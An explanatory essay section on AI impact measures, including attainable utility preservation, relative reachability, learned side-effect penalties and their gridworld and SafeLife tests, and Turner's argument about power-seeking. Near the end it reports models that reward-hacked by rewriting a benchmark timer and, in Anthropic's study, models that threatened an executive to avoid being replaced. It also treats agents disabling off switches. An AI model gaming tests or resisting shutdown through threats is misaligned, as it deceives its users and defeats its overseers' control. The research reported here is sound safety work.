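| Shut itself down | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column shows what the penalty would be if AUP ignored gains, as relative reachability does. Unlike a penalty on losses alone, AUP gives the agent a reason to avoid picking up extra resources.

Turner and colleagues used a λ of 0.67 by default, which makes the penalty for breaking the vase 0.67 × 0.53, or about 0.35. Suppose the task reward for delivering the box is 1 by the direct route and 0.95 by the detour. After the penalty, the robot gets 0.65 for going through the vase and 0.95 for going around it, assuming that the detour doesn't change its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. The penalty for gaining resources is about 0.12, so the robot does it only if this adds more than 0.12 to its task reward.

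Dividing by the scale makes the choice of units irrelevant. If someone scored both goals out of 100, breaking the vase would come to 90/170, which is still 0.53. Dividing by the scale also gives λ a fixed reference point. In the paper's test worlds, reaching the target ends the agent's activity, which takes every auxiliary goal to 0 and makes penalty divided by scale exactly 1. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target therefore ends up with 1 − λ, so it won't go to the target if λ is above 1. A designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful.

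Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown, even though nobody minds if it gets better at pursuing the right goal. Suppose the agent's two abilities are 0.9 and 0.8, and it expects a 90% chance of being switched off if it does nothing. Doing nothing then leaves it with a tenth of each ability on average, or 0.09 and 0.08. If it disables the off switch, it keeps 0.9 and 0.8. The total change is 1.53, which divided by the scale of 0.17 gives a penalty of 9. A penalty on losses alone would be 0, because neither ability is lower than if the agent had done nothing.

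This works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. If it compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, the two look almost the same, because it could still disable the switch after waiting. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. With their usual discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 under the one-step comparison, but 250 under a comparison with actual shutdown. They correct this with inaction rollouts, which predict what happens if the agent keeps doing nothing.

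So AUP can give an agent a reason to accept shutdown without any information about why people want to shut it down. But for the same reason, the agent can't distinguish a person about to switch it off from a failing battery. If the battery has a 90% chance of failing, the numbers are identical, and the agent has the same strong reason to let it fail. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalising gains can hinder changes that people want.

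Whether to count gains is a separate choice from what to measure. Krakovna and colleagues point out that relative reachability could count gains too, and that AUP could count only losses. If AUP has one auxiliary goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, it measures much the same thing as relative reachability. AUP mainly adds the option of using goals richer than reaching a particular state.

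Somebody still has to choose the auxiliary goals. Turner's first version, in 2018, tried to avoid this by including every goal that a computer could evaluate. He also proposed measuring impact in units that don't depend on human values. The agent would have a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip, and its impact budget would be a multiple of the impact of using the device. People would start with a small budget and raise it until the agent became useful. He listed the measure as value-agnostic.

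Turner also proved that if an action changes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, it must change its ability to achieve at least one other goal. He concluded that the agent could not get around the penalty. A commenter pointed out that the result follows easily for any action except doing nothing, because one can always invent a goal that rewards exactly that action. The theorem therefore guarantees some penalty for every useful action, but not a bigger penalty for dangerous actions than for harmless ones.

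*Conservative Agency* uses a short list of goals and doesn't assume that the correct one is on it. In the paper's small test worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent a side effect. If the abilities to achieve different goals also rise and fall together in the real world, it may not matter much which goals are on the list, and designers could choose them without knowing what people value.

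### The argument from power

In September 2019, Turner began a sequence of posts called *Reframing Impact*, in which he gave a different reason to expect AUP to work. He started by agreeing with the critics that impact depends on what people want. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a lot to people who are running late and hardly at all to anyone else. On this view, an event has an impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want.

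Some events are bad for almost any goal, so recognising them doesn't require a theory of human values. If an asteroid destroyed the Earth, it would be bad for people, for trout, and for an AI that only wanted to build red cubes. Turner calls such events objective catastrophes, and he thinks most human catastrophes are of this kind.

He then asks why an AI would cause such a catastrophe. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and no risk of being switched off. An AI whose goal people don't share would therefore benefit from gaining resources and control, and past a certain point it could only take them from people. Turner's "catastrophic convergence conjecture" is that goals that don't match ours tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent a reason to seek power. If it is true, an agent that gained nothing by seeking power would usually have no reason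 to cause a catastrophe, even if its goal were badly wrong.

Turner offers an answer to the usual argument that human values are too complicated to write down. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving out a single value could ruin the future. For example, an AI that knew everything about human values except boredom might repeat one excellent experience forever. Turner accepts that values are fragile in this way, but argues that people's ability to pursue them is not. People who still have energy, time and control over their future can work out the details themselves, so designers don't have to describe what is good, provided the AI leaves people able to pursue it.

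If an AI's task is to make paperclips and its designers penalise gains in power, it receives a large penalty for building many factories or copying itself. It receives a much smaller penalty for making its existing production line a little more efficient, which still produces more paperclips. The AI also has to estimate only how its own abilities will change, not whether walking north instead of south will eventually cause a tornado somewhere. This avoids much of the trouble with sneezes and atoms.

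Turner compares earlier impact measures to tripwires. Their designers hope that the AI can't do anything terrible without touching one, but the AI still has a reason to look for a way past them. To remove that reason, his later version of AUP penalises the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own main goal, on the grounds that any power worth seizing would help it with that goal. Because this version needs no list of auxiliary goals, it partly answers the objection by Lindner and colleagues that designers would have to choose goals that stand in for human preferences.

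Turner claims that other safeguards leave a hard problem unsolved. One is a quantilizer, an AI that picks at random from the best few per cent of a set of ordinary plans instead of choosing the best one. *Reframing Impact* objects that somebody has to supply a set of plans that is safe to pick from, and that more of the plans could be catastrophic if the AI is already powerful. Another is corrigibility, which means that an AI accepts correction. Turner was excited about this idea but worried that an AI might act so quickly that people lost the ability to correct it.

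Part of the argument has good theoretical support. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves in a formal model that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. This makes it more plausible that a badly specified goal would be dangerous and that the danger would come from power. It is not evidence that a penalty can remove the danger, and the thesis doesn't offer a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

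Turner acknowledges that the conjecture also has exceptions. An AI could cause a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid, without gaining any power for itself. An AI whose goal was to harm people would do so as an end in itself. The conjecture leaves out harm that builds up when many people deploy similar systems, none of which causes a catastrophe alone.

A bigger problem may be turning the idea into a formula. "Don't gain power" is a short instruction, but AUP only measures the agent's own ability to achieve particular goals, so it might miss other ways of gaining power, such as the agent building a second agent to act for it. Turner thought there was a decent chance that no simple version without loopholes exists. He was still hopeful, partly because power helps with so many goals that there should be many ways to measure it, at least one of which might work.

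## The case that the needed values are few and can be learned

Others take a position between the critics and the defenders of a general measure. They think an AI needs some information about what people mind, but far less than alignment requires, and that it can learn this from people, so programmers don't have to write it down.

### Predicting which changes people would call important

Yudkowsky argued about this with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later led a language-model alignment team at OpenAI, in the comments on *Low impact*, an Arbital page that Yudkowsky created. LessWrong's copy of the page doesn't name the commenters, but one mentions editing the page, which suggests it is Yudkowsky, and the other takes a position that Christiano defended under his own name elsewhere on Arbital.

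The page contrasts a general measure of impact with a list of things the AI must not disturb, a list that would probably leave something out. Christiano thought nobody would seriously use such a list. He proposed an agent that avoids a change if it predicts that a human, when asked, would call it problematic. People would only have to give the agent enough information to predict their answers.

An agent that can learn which changes are big, but not which are important, can still reason that a big change might be important. If 1% of big changes are important, a reasonable learner should predict importance at least as well as a rule that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important. Christiano concluded that this agent could behave at least as well as one whose designers taught it a measure of impact and used that measure to avoid or flag big changes.

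Suppose that an important change reduces people's welfare by 1,000 units and that avoiding any change reduces it by 5. If the agent knows only that 1% of big changes are important, it expects each one to reduce welfare by 10, so it avoids them all. In effect, it has an impact penalty of 10 per big change. The agent therefore falls back on an impact penalty when it knows very little about people, and anything more it learns should improve on that.

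For example, the agent might learn to sort 1,000 big changes into a suspicious group of 100, of which 9 are important, and a group of 900, of which only 1 is. It expects a penalty of 90 for a change in the first group and about 1.1 for a change in the second, so it avoids the first group and goes ahead with the second.

| Agent | Changes avoided | Important changes it makes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
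| Knows only which changes are big | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Has learned to sort them | 100 | 1 | 1,500 |

The second agent does much better on average, but it makes one important change that the cruder agent would have avoided. People should be happy with that trade if the change is a broken vase, but not if it's a catastrophe. In that case, the agent needs to know that the harm is much greater than 1,000. If it put the harm at a million, it would expect each change in the second group to do about 1,100 in harm, and it would avoid those too. So Christiano's argument requires the agent to know which changes people might mind and roughly how bad the worst ones are.

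Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been imagining an explicit list either. He worried that people would fail to teach an AI the whole category of things to avoid, even if it could generalise from their examples. He would have worried much less if there were a simple concept that covered everything the AI shouldn't do, still permitted the large acts people might need from it, and held up when a powerful system searched for exceptions.

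His first objection was that people can check only so much. Ten people might each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 in total. If the AI notices a possible catastrophe but ranks it 1,000th on its list of concerns, nobody looks at it that day. At Christiano's figure of 1%, about 10 of 1,000 flagged changes would be important, and the team would miss an average of 5 to 6 of them if the AI's ranking were no better than chance.

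Christiano expected a few obvious things to need checking, while Yudkowsky expected a huge number of false alarms, because a limited AI might not know enough to tell them from real problems. A more knowledgeable AI would be better at ranking the things to check. But it could also think of more dangerous plans, so it's unclear whether checking would get easier.

Yudkowsky's other objection was that the predictor might generalise badly. Image classifiers sometimes label static as an object, and he expected a system trained to flag dangerous plans to make similar mistakes. The AI's planner would search for plans that don't get flagged, so it would tend to find the dangerous ones the system missed. If people understood which simple idea of impact the AI was using, they could be more confident about what would happen when it gained new options.

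Christiano had already identified the same risk. He was most concerned about the change from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter one with clever plans, which might be chosen partly because they looked low-impact. He also acknowledged that a learner might not use "big change" in the way he described, and might instead settle on a rule that does better in simple situations and worse in unfamiliar ones.

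This limits the claim that a learner does "at least as well". If the agent does better than guessing 1% on the changes it trained on, it will probably do better on similar changes. But nothing guarantees this for changes chosen by a much more capable planner.

In a comment on another Arbital page, Christiano (2016) discussed how training might deal with dangers nobody thought of, using the example of an AI meant to make safe burritos. Its designers could show it a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it as bad. Alternatively, they could show it only good burritos and have it stay close to those, which rules out the toxin without anyone having to think of it. An agent trained the second way needs fewer examples of harm, but it will also reject many good burritos.

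Yudkowsky (2015) pointed out a less obvious way for a system to fail when it predicts a person's answers instead of asking the questions. Someone who has actually answered 99 earlier questions might answer the hundredth differently from someone who hasn't seen them. So even if the system correctly predicts what a person would say, it can be wrong about what they would say after thinking the plan through.

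Christiano preferred learning because it had a better track record than working things out by hand, it fitted existing systems, and "low impact" seemed unlikely to have a clean theoretical definition. The first two reasons look even stronger ten years later, since AI systems now get most of their abilities from training.

He thought it was an empirical question which parts of the problem would be hard to learn. Yudkowsky worried that the answer might come too late. If a small system failed, people could say that a smarter one would do better, and if it succeeded, the test might have been too similar to its training.

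### Why impact may be easier to learn than value

Naiff and Goel call the part of value learning that a low-impact agent needs "impact value learning". An AI that had learned everything people value would avoid harmful side effects automatically, so impact value learning can't be harder than learning all of those values. Naiff and Goel give several reasons to think it is easier.

One argument is that an impact measure has to be accurate only for plans near or below the level of impact the designers will tolerate. Suppose this level is 10, and the true impacts are 2 for taking a detour, 40 for breaking a vase and 5,000 for burning down the house. A bad measure might score them 4, 25 and 300. All three scores are wrong, the last by a factor of more than 16, but the robot still takes the detour and avoids breaking the vase or burning down the house.

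Overestimating an impact also does fairly little harm. If the measure scores the detour at 12, the robot stays where it is and somebody has to fetch the box. Researchers call this kind of lost performance an "alignment tax". An AI that maximises a learned account of what people value has no similarly safe kind of error, because it tends to pursue whatever that account overrates.

But underestimating an impact can cause serious harm. If the measure scores burning down the house at 9, the robot may do it, and an AI that searches thousands of plans for the most rewarding one under 10 is likely to find such a mistake. So the argument from cautious errors is convincing only if training makes underestimates very rare, which is much the same problem Yudkowsky raised.

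Proxies, such as the disappearance of the Moon, make the learning easier in a similar way. People who label examples for the AI don't need to separate what they care about from what merely changes along with it. If a proxy sometimes changes when nothing important does, it causes another false alarm.

Naiff and Goel also expect people to agree more about impact than about value. Their example is that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful, though they would have disagreed about whether it was good. When two people do disagree about the size of an impact, the AI can use the higher estimate:

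d(both people) = max(d(first person), d(second person))

When two people disagree about how large an action's impact would be, an AI can use the higher estimate, which ensures that it won't do something either of them considers large. There is no equally simple way to combine their opinions about what is good. If one person wants a dam and the other wants to keep the valley, taking the higher score for each option doesn't settle whether to build the dam.

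The rule works less well as it takes more people's objections into account. Among millions of people, somebody will probably object strongly to almost any action, so the AI will have to do nothing. Designers could ignore the most extreme estimates, but then they would be deciding whose objections count.

People's views on the size of an impact also depend on their values more than the example of Poland suggests. Some people consider destroying a human embryo in a laboratory trivial and others consider it a death, even though they agree completely about what physically happens. A rule that uses the higher estimate would treat the impact as large and stop an AI from helping with embryo research. That might be acceptable for the sake of caution, but the rule is not neutral between the two sides.

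Naiff and Goel list as open questions whether an AI can learn an impact measure from human data and whether this is easier than learning a reward. They didn't run experiments on any of this, but they suggest starting with a model that already understands a good deal about the world and then training it, or a separate classifier, on people's ratings of how impactful different outcomes are. This would avoid having to define impact first. They also warn that the model might learn to manipulate the classifier.

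### Three ways to learn about side effects from people

Researchers had already built small systems that learn which side effects to avoid. Lindner and colleagues describe several of them as alternatives to impact penalties. These systems are fairly concrete examples of what "some information about values" might be.

The first method gets information from the state of the room before the robot does anything. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, share Amodei and colleagues' assumption that people have mostly arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room is evidence that someone has been walking around it. The method works as follows:

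1. The robot observes the state in which people have left the environment.
2. It considers different reward functions that the people might have had, and how someone with each of them would probably have behaved.
3. It looks for the reward function that makes the observed state most likely.
4. It adds this to the reward for its own task and plans with the combined reward.

Suppose the owner has crossed the room once a day for 30 days. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have taken the short route through it about half the time, and the chance of it surviving would be 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. If she cared and walked around it 99% of the time, the chance of it surviving would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. So seeing the vase intact once is enough for the robot to conclude that she cares about it.

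The researchers tested the method in very small simulated worlds. The robot avoided breaking a vase, and it also learned things that a penalty on change couldn't have taught it. When it found that someone had been collecting apples in a basket, it inferred that it should collect apples too.

However, it failed to protect a vase that the person would never have walked into anyway. That vase would be intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learns nothing by seeing it. This is a serious limitation for a capable AI, which could damage many things that no human has ever been able to damage. For example, if destroying the ozone layer would take a machine that doesn't exist yet, the fact that people haven't destroyed it is no evidence about whether they want it. The robot also has to know how the world works and what the person could have done. Otherwise, it might decide that she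 likes the dust on top of her wardrobe.

The second method is for the robot to ask the user which features of the environment it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the environment as a list of features, such as whether the rug is clean or a door is open. The user may have already said that the robot can change some features and must not change others. The robot treats changing any other feature as forbidden until it asks, but it can ask only a limited number of questions.

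Suppose the robot has three ways to fetch the box. Crossing the rug is worth 10 and leaves the rug dirty, using the side door is worth 8 and leaves the door open, and a long detour is worth 5 and changes nothing. The robot may ask one question.

- If it asks about the rug and the answer is yes, it gets 10. If the answer is no, it has to take the detour and gets 5, when asking about the door might have got it 8. The most it can regret is 3.
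- If it asks about the door and the answer is yes, it gets 8, when asking about the rug might have got it 10. If the answer is no, it gets 5, when it might have got 10. The most it can regret is 5.

The robot asks about the rug because that question has the smaller worst-case regret. Zhang and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds the question, or set of questions, with the smallest worst-case regret. In simulations, it was faster than a more exhaustive search and chose better questions than the best existing rule of thumb.

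This method needs very little information about values. With 20 features, there are over a million possible combinations of what the user might permit, but 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right one. The robot usually needs fewer answers, since it can ignore features that no good plan would change.

But somebody has to choose the features, and much of the human judgement goes into this choice. If the list has only one feature for the rug, permission to leave footprints on it may also be permission to burn it. For a cancer cure, the list would have to cover hormones, pensions and family sizes, and Yudkowsky's checkers would again have too much to check.

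Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, have the agent learn a separate penalty for side effects after deployment, either from human feedback, such as approval, corrections or demonstrations, or from its own exploration. To plan, the agent first finds the best possible score on its task. Then it picks the plan with the lowest learned penalty among those that score within a fixed distance of that best score, called the slack.

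For example, suppose the robot's best plan for pushing a box across a room scores 100 but drags the box over a rug, which has a penalty of 8. Another plan scores 93 and touches only the edge of the rug, with a penalty of 1. A third avoids the rug but scores 70. With a slack of 10, the robot considers only plans that score at least 90, so it picks the second, which has the lower penalty of the two that qualify. The designer doesn't have to choose λ, but does have to decide how much performance the robot may give up.

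This could solve Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, in which no value of λ made the agent choose oxygen over poison when both reactions earned 10. Once people have told the agent that they mind the poison but not the oxygen, it picks the oxygen reaction even with zero slack. If the oxygen reaction earned only 8, the agent would need a slack of at least 2 to pick it.

In the paper's simulations, the approach reduced side effects, but different kinds of feedback led the agent to different mistakes about which effects people minded. Someone who demonstrates one good route doesn't show whether the other routes are bad, and someone who judges actions one at a time may miss harm that builds up over several.

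Learning after deployment also depends on people being able to give feedback before anything too bad happens. A robot can learn about rugs by dirtying one, but people can't teach an AI about pandemics by letting it cause one.

All three methods support the claim that an agent can avoid specific side effects with a small amount of information about people. They provide little evidence about an agent that can invent new kinds of side effect, because in each case the researchers chose a small world and wrote down its important features in advance.

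### Shah's reply to Armstrong

Rohin Shah, who led the work on inferring preferences from the state of a room, also responded to Armstrong's 2021 argument. Armstrong argued that a powerful AI can't avoid affecting the world, and that human values determine which effects are large or dangerous. Shah agreed that any realistic safe AI would contain some information about human values, but thought this was a very weak conclusion. In his view, GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, already contained a great deal of this information, possibly more than he did, and a designer would have to work hard to keep it out of a more advanced system.

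Shah saw no reason to accept the much stronger conclusion that designers have to build in all human values. He thought an AI could do whatever a well-motivated human would do when working for someone else. A good personal assistant knows quite a lot about her employer but doesn't need a theory of what he would want in every strange philosophical case.

Armstrong put a test case to another commenter, and Shah also answered it. In this case, an AI knows that its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, and that both would take the world into unfamiliar territory. Shah answered that the AI should do what the assistant would do: give the human accurate information about both options and ask which one to choose. If the answer depended on the order of the questions, the AI could ask how the human would like to be asked. If that didn't help either, it could choose at random.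 Shah generally expected such cases to be unlikely, solvable by deferring to people, or not very important.

This greatly reduces the information needed, but not to zero. The assistant still has to notice when her employer would want to make a decision. In Armstrong's swimming pool example, a robot that asks about the bucket of water does no harm, but it can't ask about every drop it moves, so it has to suspect that this water might be special. Shah's proposal therefore relies on something like Christiano's predictor to estimate which changes are likely enough to matter that the robot should ask about them.

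Another participant proposed a stricter version. The AI would take an action only if it looked less than 1% like causing destruction, less than 1% like something its supervisor would dislike, and so on for a number of other descriptions. If no action passed, it would do nothing and wait for a human to examine the problem. Someone replied that an AI searching for plans that met handwritten criteria would find ones that violated other criteria nobody had written down. By this argument, the criteria might work as a final check, but the AI couldn't use them to generate its plans.

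Shah clarified that his claim was about disasters that happen because an AI doesn't know what people want. When another commenter listed ways advanced AI could go badly, including AI-written arguments designed to persuade and threats against people, Shah said that most of these weren't failures of that kind. With a threat, everyone already knows which outcome is bad, and the difficulty is deciding what to do about it.

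### Knowing what people mind and acting on it

Shah's reply depends on a claim about what capable systems know, and language models have since made that claim much easier to defend. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that plans to free up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. If the AI didn't know that people valued music, it might not mention the loss of the music as an effect of the plan. A current language model asked to list the plan's drawbacks would almost certainly mention it.

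In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He stressed that it could put these judgments in writing, so designers could use them, but that this didn't mean GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence about how people see such judgements. The study compared advice on ethical dilemmas from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with advice from the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Americans who rated both found the model's advice slightly more moral and trustworthy.

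This is encouraging for Shah's position, but it tests something easier than avoiding side effects. A person who writes in about a dilemma has already picked out the facts that matter, whereas an agent working through a company's files has to notice for itself that a folder it is about to delete contains the only copy of someone's thesis.

It also has to act on what it notices. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models sometimes got high scores on programming tasks by cheating. One model, given a program to speed up, rewrote the timer so that it would always show a fast result. When METR described this kind of behaviour to OpenAI's o3 and asked whether it fitted the user's intentions, o3 answered no ten times out of ten. But o3 also cheated in this way, and often continued after METR told it not to.

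Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) provides a closer example of a side effect than cheating on a test. It placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies with access to email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him, though nobody had asked them to. Some acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was unethical and went ahead anyway. Direct instructions against such behaviour made it much less frequent but didn't stop it completely.

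The researchers designed this scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect itself, so the results are weak evidence of how often the behaviour would happen in ordinary use. They are better evidence that, in these cases, the models had the information about values they needed and it did not prevent the behaviour.

Other failures would be harder to interpret. If a developer's internal tests showed that a new model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, this would be good evidence that a capable agent can still do things nobody authorised.

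Crossing the limits wouldn't show whether the model understood them or misjudged where they were. The difference matters for impact measures. If the model misjudged the limits, it needed more or better information about what people wanted. If it understood them, more information would probably not have helped, because the problem was in how its training had connected that knowledge to its actions. Asking the model separately whether each action was within scope, as METR did with o3, would give some evidence of which is true.

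Exceeding the authorised scope is also different from causing effects that people mind. An agent could read a harmless file without permission, or do a lot of damage with tools it was allowed to use.

The most direct way to use what language models know would be to have one estimate how much people would mind each action, then subtract that estimate from the agent's reward. The model would be a more or less ready-made version of Christiano's predictor, and designers would need to supply few values by hand. But training would reward the agent for any harmful action that the model failed to recognise as harmful, so Yudkowsky's objection about optimisation would still apply.

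## Whether the measures that worked in tests were free of human values

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested relative reachability and AUP on small agents. In many of the tests, the agents avoided a side effect that nobody had specified. This seems to be evidence that a measure can work without information about human values, but the researchers may have put some of that information into the tests.

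### Relative reachability in gridworlds

The first tests used gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds where an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues trained their agents with a simple method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state.

In one world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer path pushes the box to the right, where the agent can still move it. The researchers gave each agent a hidden performance score, on which 1 meant the behaviour they wanted and 0 meant the unsafe behaviour.

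An agent with no penalty scored 0, as did an agent with the simplest penalty, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. Pushing the box in either direction makes an exact return impossible, so both paths got the maximum penalty. Agents penalized with relative reachability or a version of AUP scored close to 1, because pushing the box into the corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it to the right.

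Two other worlds had conveyor belts, one carrying sushi to a hungry person and one carrying a vase towards a fall. Agents with no penalty already scored 0.8 and 0.98. Krakovna and colleagues used these worlds to check whether a penalty would create new problems. The results depended mainly on the baseline.

In a fourth world, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached the goal. With the initial inaction baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP left the switch alone only when the measure penalised gains in ability as well as losses.

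The researchers also used the hidden score to choose the penalty strength. They tried eight values of λ, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best in each world. The agents never saw this score, but it expressed what the designers really wanted, so some information about their preferences reached the agents through λ. The experiment therefore shows that a good λ existed for the penalties that did well, but finding one without a reliable score to check against would be harder.

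### AUP in gridworlds

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, used five gridworlds, each with one possible mistake:

- pushing a crate into a corner
- bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
- disabling an off switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person

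By default, the agent had 30 auxiliary goals. Each goal gave every state a random number between 0 and 1, so none was specifically about crates or people. The agent explored at random for 4,000 rounds, then mostly followed what it had learned for 2,000 more. Most versions used a perfect model of the world to predict up to nine steps ahead.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
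| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| AUP without the model | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP counting losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Full AUP | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Full AUP was the only agent in this table to pass all five tests, but this isn't good evidence that random goals work better than counting reachable states. Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it ignored gains in ability, and the vase test because of its baseline. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and also counted gains.

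The earlier result that about five random goals were enough came from the world with the crate. If the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, the researchers would have expected to need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't push the crate into the corner".

### AUP in SafeLife

Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states. This is easy with fifty states, which make 2,500 pairs, but a billion states make 10¹⁸ pairs. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, who built a much larger set of test worlds, wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds of this size.

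SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Simple patterns can develop into chaotic ones. The agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells, and can disturb a moving pattern just by getting close to it.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. Three tasks rewarded the agent for keeping grey cells alive in marked areas, and one rewarded it for removing red cells. Green cells had no effect on the reward. The paper measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have looked if the agent had never touched them. A perfect score was 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4.

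They gave the agent only one auxiliary goal, which they generated as follows:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and saved what it saw.
2. The researchers used these images to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. This one compressed each image to a single number.
3. The auxiliary goal was to make that number as large as possible. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do this from different situations.
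4. The agent then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, with an AUP penalty for changing its ability to achieve the auxiliary goal. The researchers gradually raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

They compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm but had no penalty.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with no penalty | AUP's side effects as a share of those with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
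| Grow grey cells, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Grow grey cells, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Grow grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

These are good results for an agent that had no information about green cells. Wainwright and Eckersley had suspected that avoiding side effects would always make an agent worse at its task, but AUP did better than the unpenalised agent on two of the four tasks.

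The benefit was uneven, though. The largest reduction came on the first task in the table, which the researchers also used to tune their settings. When they tested more settings on that task, the default ones left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. The paper suggests that AUP's results depend on which randomly generated worlds the agent gets.

Turner and colleagues also tested a much cruder penalty, which roughly counted how many cells differed from their starting values. It caused fewer side effects than AUP on the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. On the third task, where yellow cells kept appearing, it usually earned no reward. The other three worlds hardly change on their own, so keeping everything as it was is a good way to protect the green cells. A penalty that people wouldn't trust in a real house can therefore look quite safe in these tests.

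These agents were all small, even for 2020. The main networks had three hidden layers, and a full AUP run took about eight hours on one graphics processor. The agents couldn't look for ways around the penalty as a capable planner might, so the results provide little evidence about whether AUP would restrain such a planner.

The later paper *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife, and identified a major problem in defining a side-effect measure that works across many settings.

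*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts λ while the system runs, using statistical methods that keep the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes within a limit. This adjustment addresses the problem of choosing λ without a hidden score. But someone has to decide which outcomes are undesirable, and limiting their long-run rate offers little reassurance if one of them is a catastrophe.

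### Where the researchers' judgement came in

Any test of a safety measure needs people to decide what counts as safe. The researchers decided that a crate in a corner was bad and that green cells mattered. These decisions affected the scores, but the agents were never given them, so they don't show that the measure itself needs information about values. Choices that change the penalty might show that.

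One such choice is which features of the world the state records. Suppose the two vases in the earlier room are replaced by a soap bubble and a family heirloom. The robot still can't restore what it breaks, and losing either object makes two of the four states unreachable. With no discounting, relative reachability therefore gives each loss a penalty of 0.5.

If the route through the bubble earns 10 and the route through the heirloom vase earns 10.1, the robot breaks the vase to gain 0.1. Changing λ doesn't help, because the two penalties are always equal.

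Now suppose the state also records the bubble's colour, and the robot can bring out any of nine colours by moving a lamp. The bubble has ten possible conditions, including burst, and the vase still has two, which makes twenty states. Bursting the bubble rules out eighteen of them, for a penalty of 0.9. Breaking the vase rules out ten, for a penalty of 0.5. Describing the bubble in more detail had the same effect as deciding that it was more valuable than the vase, though nobody made that decision.

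The description also determines what counts as restoring something. If it records only "a vase on the table", the robot can smash an heirloom vase, replace it with a cheap one and get no lasting penalty. If it treats every bubble as a separate object, blowing a new one doesn't make up for bursting the old one.

The obvious repair is to weight the states, as Krakovna and colleagues suggested. The penalty for breaking an object is then the total weight of the states it rules out:

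penalty for the vase = w(both) + w(vase only)

penalty for the bubble = w(both) + w(bubble only)

Subtracting the bubble's penalty from the vase's leaves w(vase only) − w(bubble only). So the vase gets the larger penalty only if the designer gives more weight to a room with just the vase than to a room with just the bubble. For example, if "vase only" has a weight of 0.85 and the other three states have 0.05 each, the penalty is 0.9 for the vase and 0.1 for the bubble. This choice of weights contains a very small amount of information about what people value.

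Somebody also has to decide what counts as doing nothing. An agent in a gridworld can safely stand still, but an AI driving along a winding road would crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the penalty is measured against doing nothing, the AI would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but whoever defines it has to know what safe driving looks like, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is hard to define such a baseline in a way that works for every task.

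The choice of test worlds also matters, because the researchers built each gridworld around the mistake they wanted to study and included very few things that could change. In the world with the box, the push that removed more options was also the one they considered unsafe. A world with both a bubble and an heirloom would have been a harder test, because the measure would have had to rank two permanent losses.

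### What random goals prove

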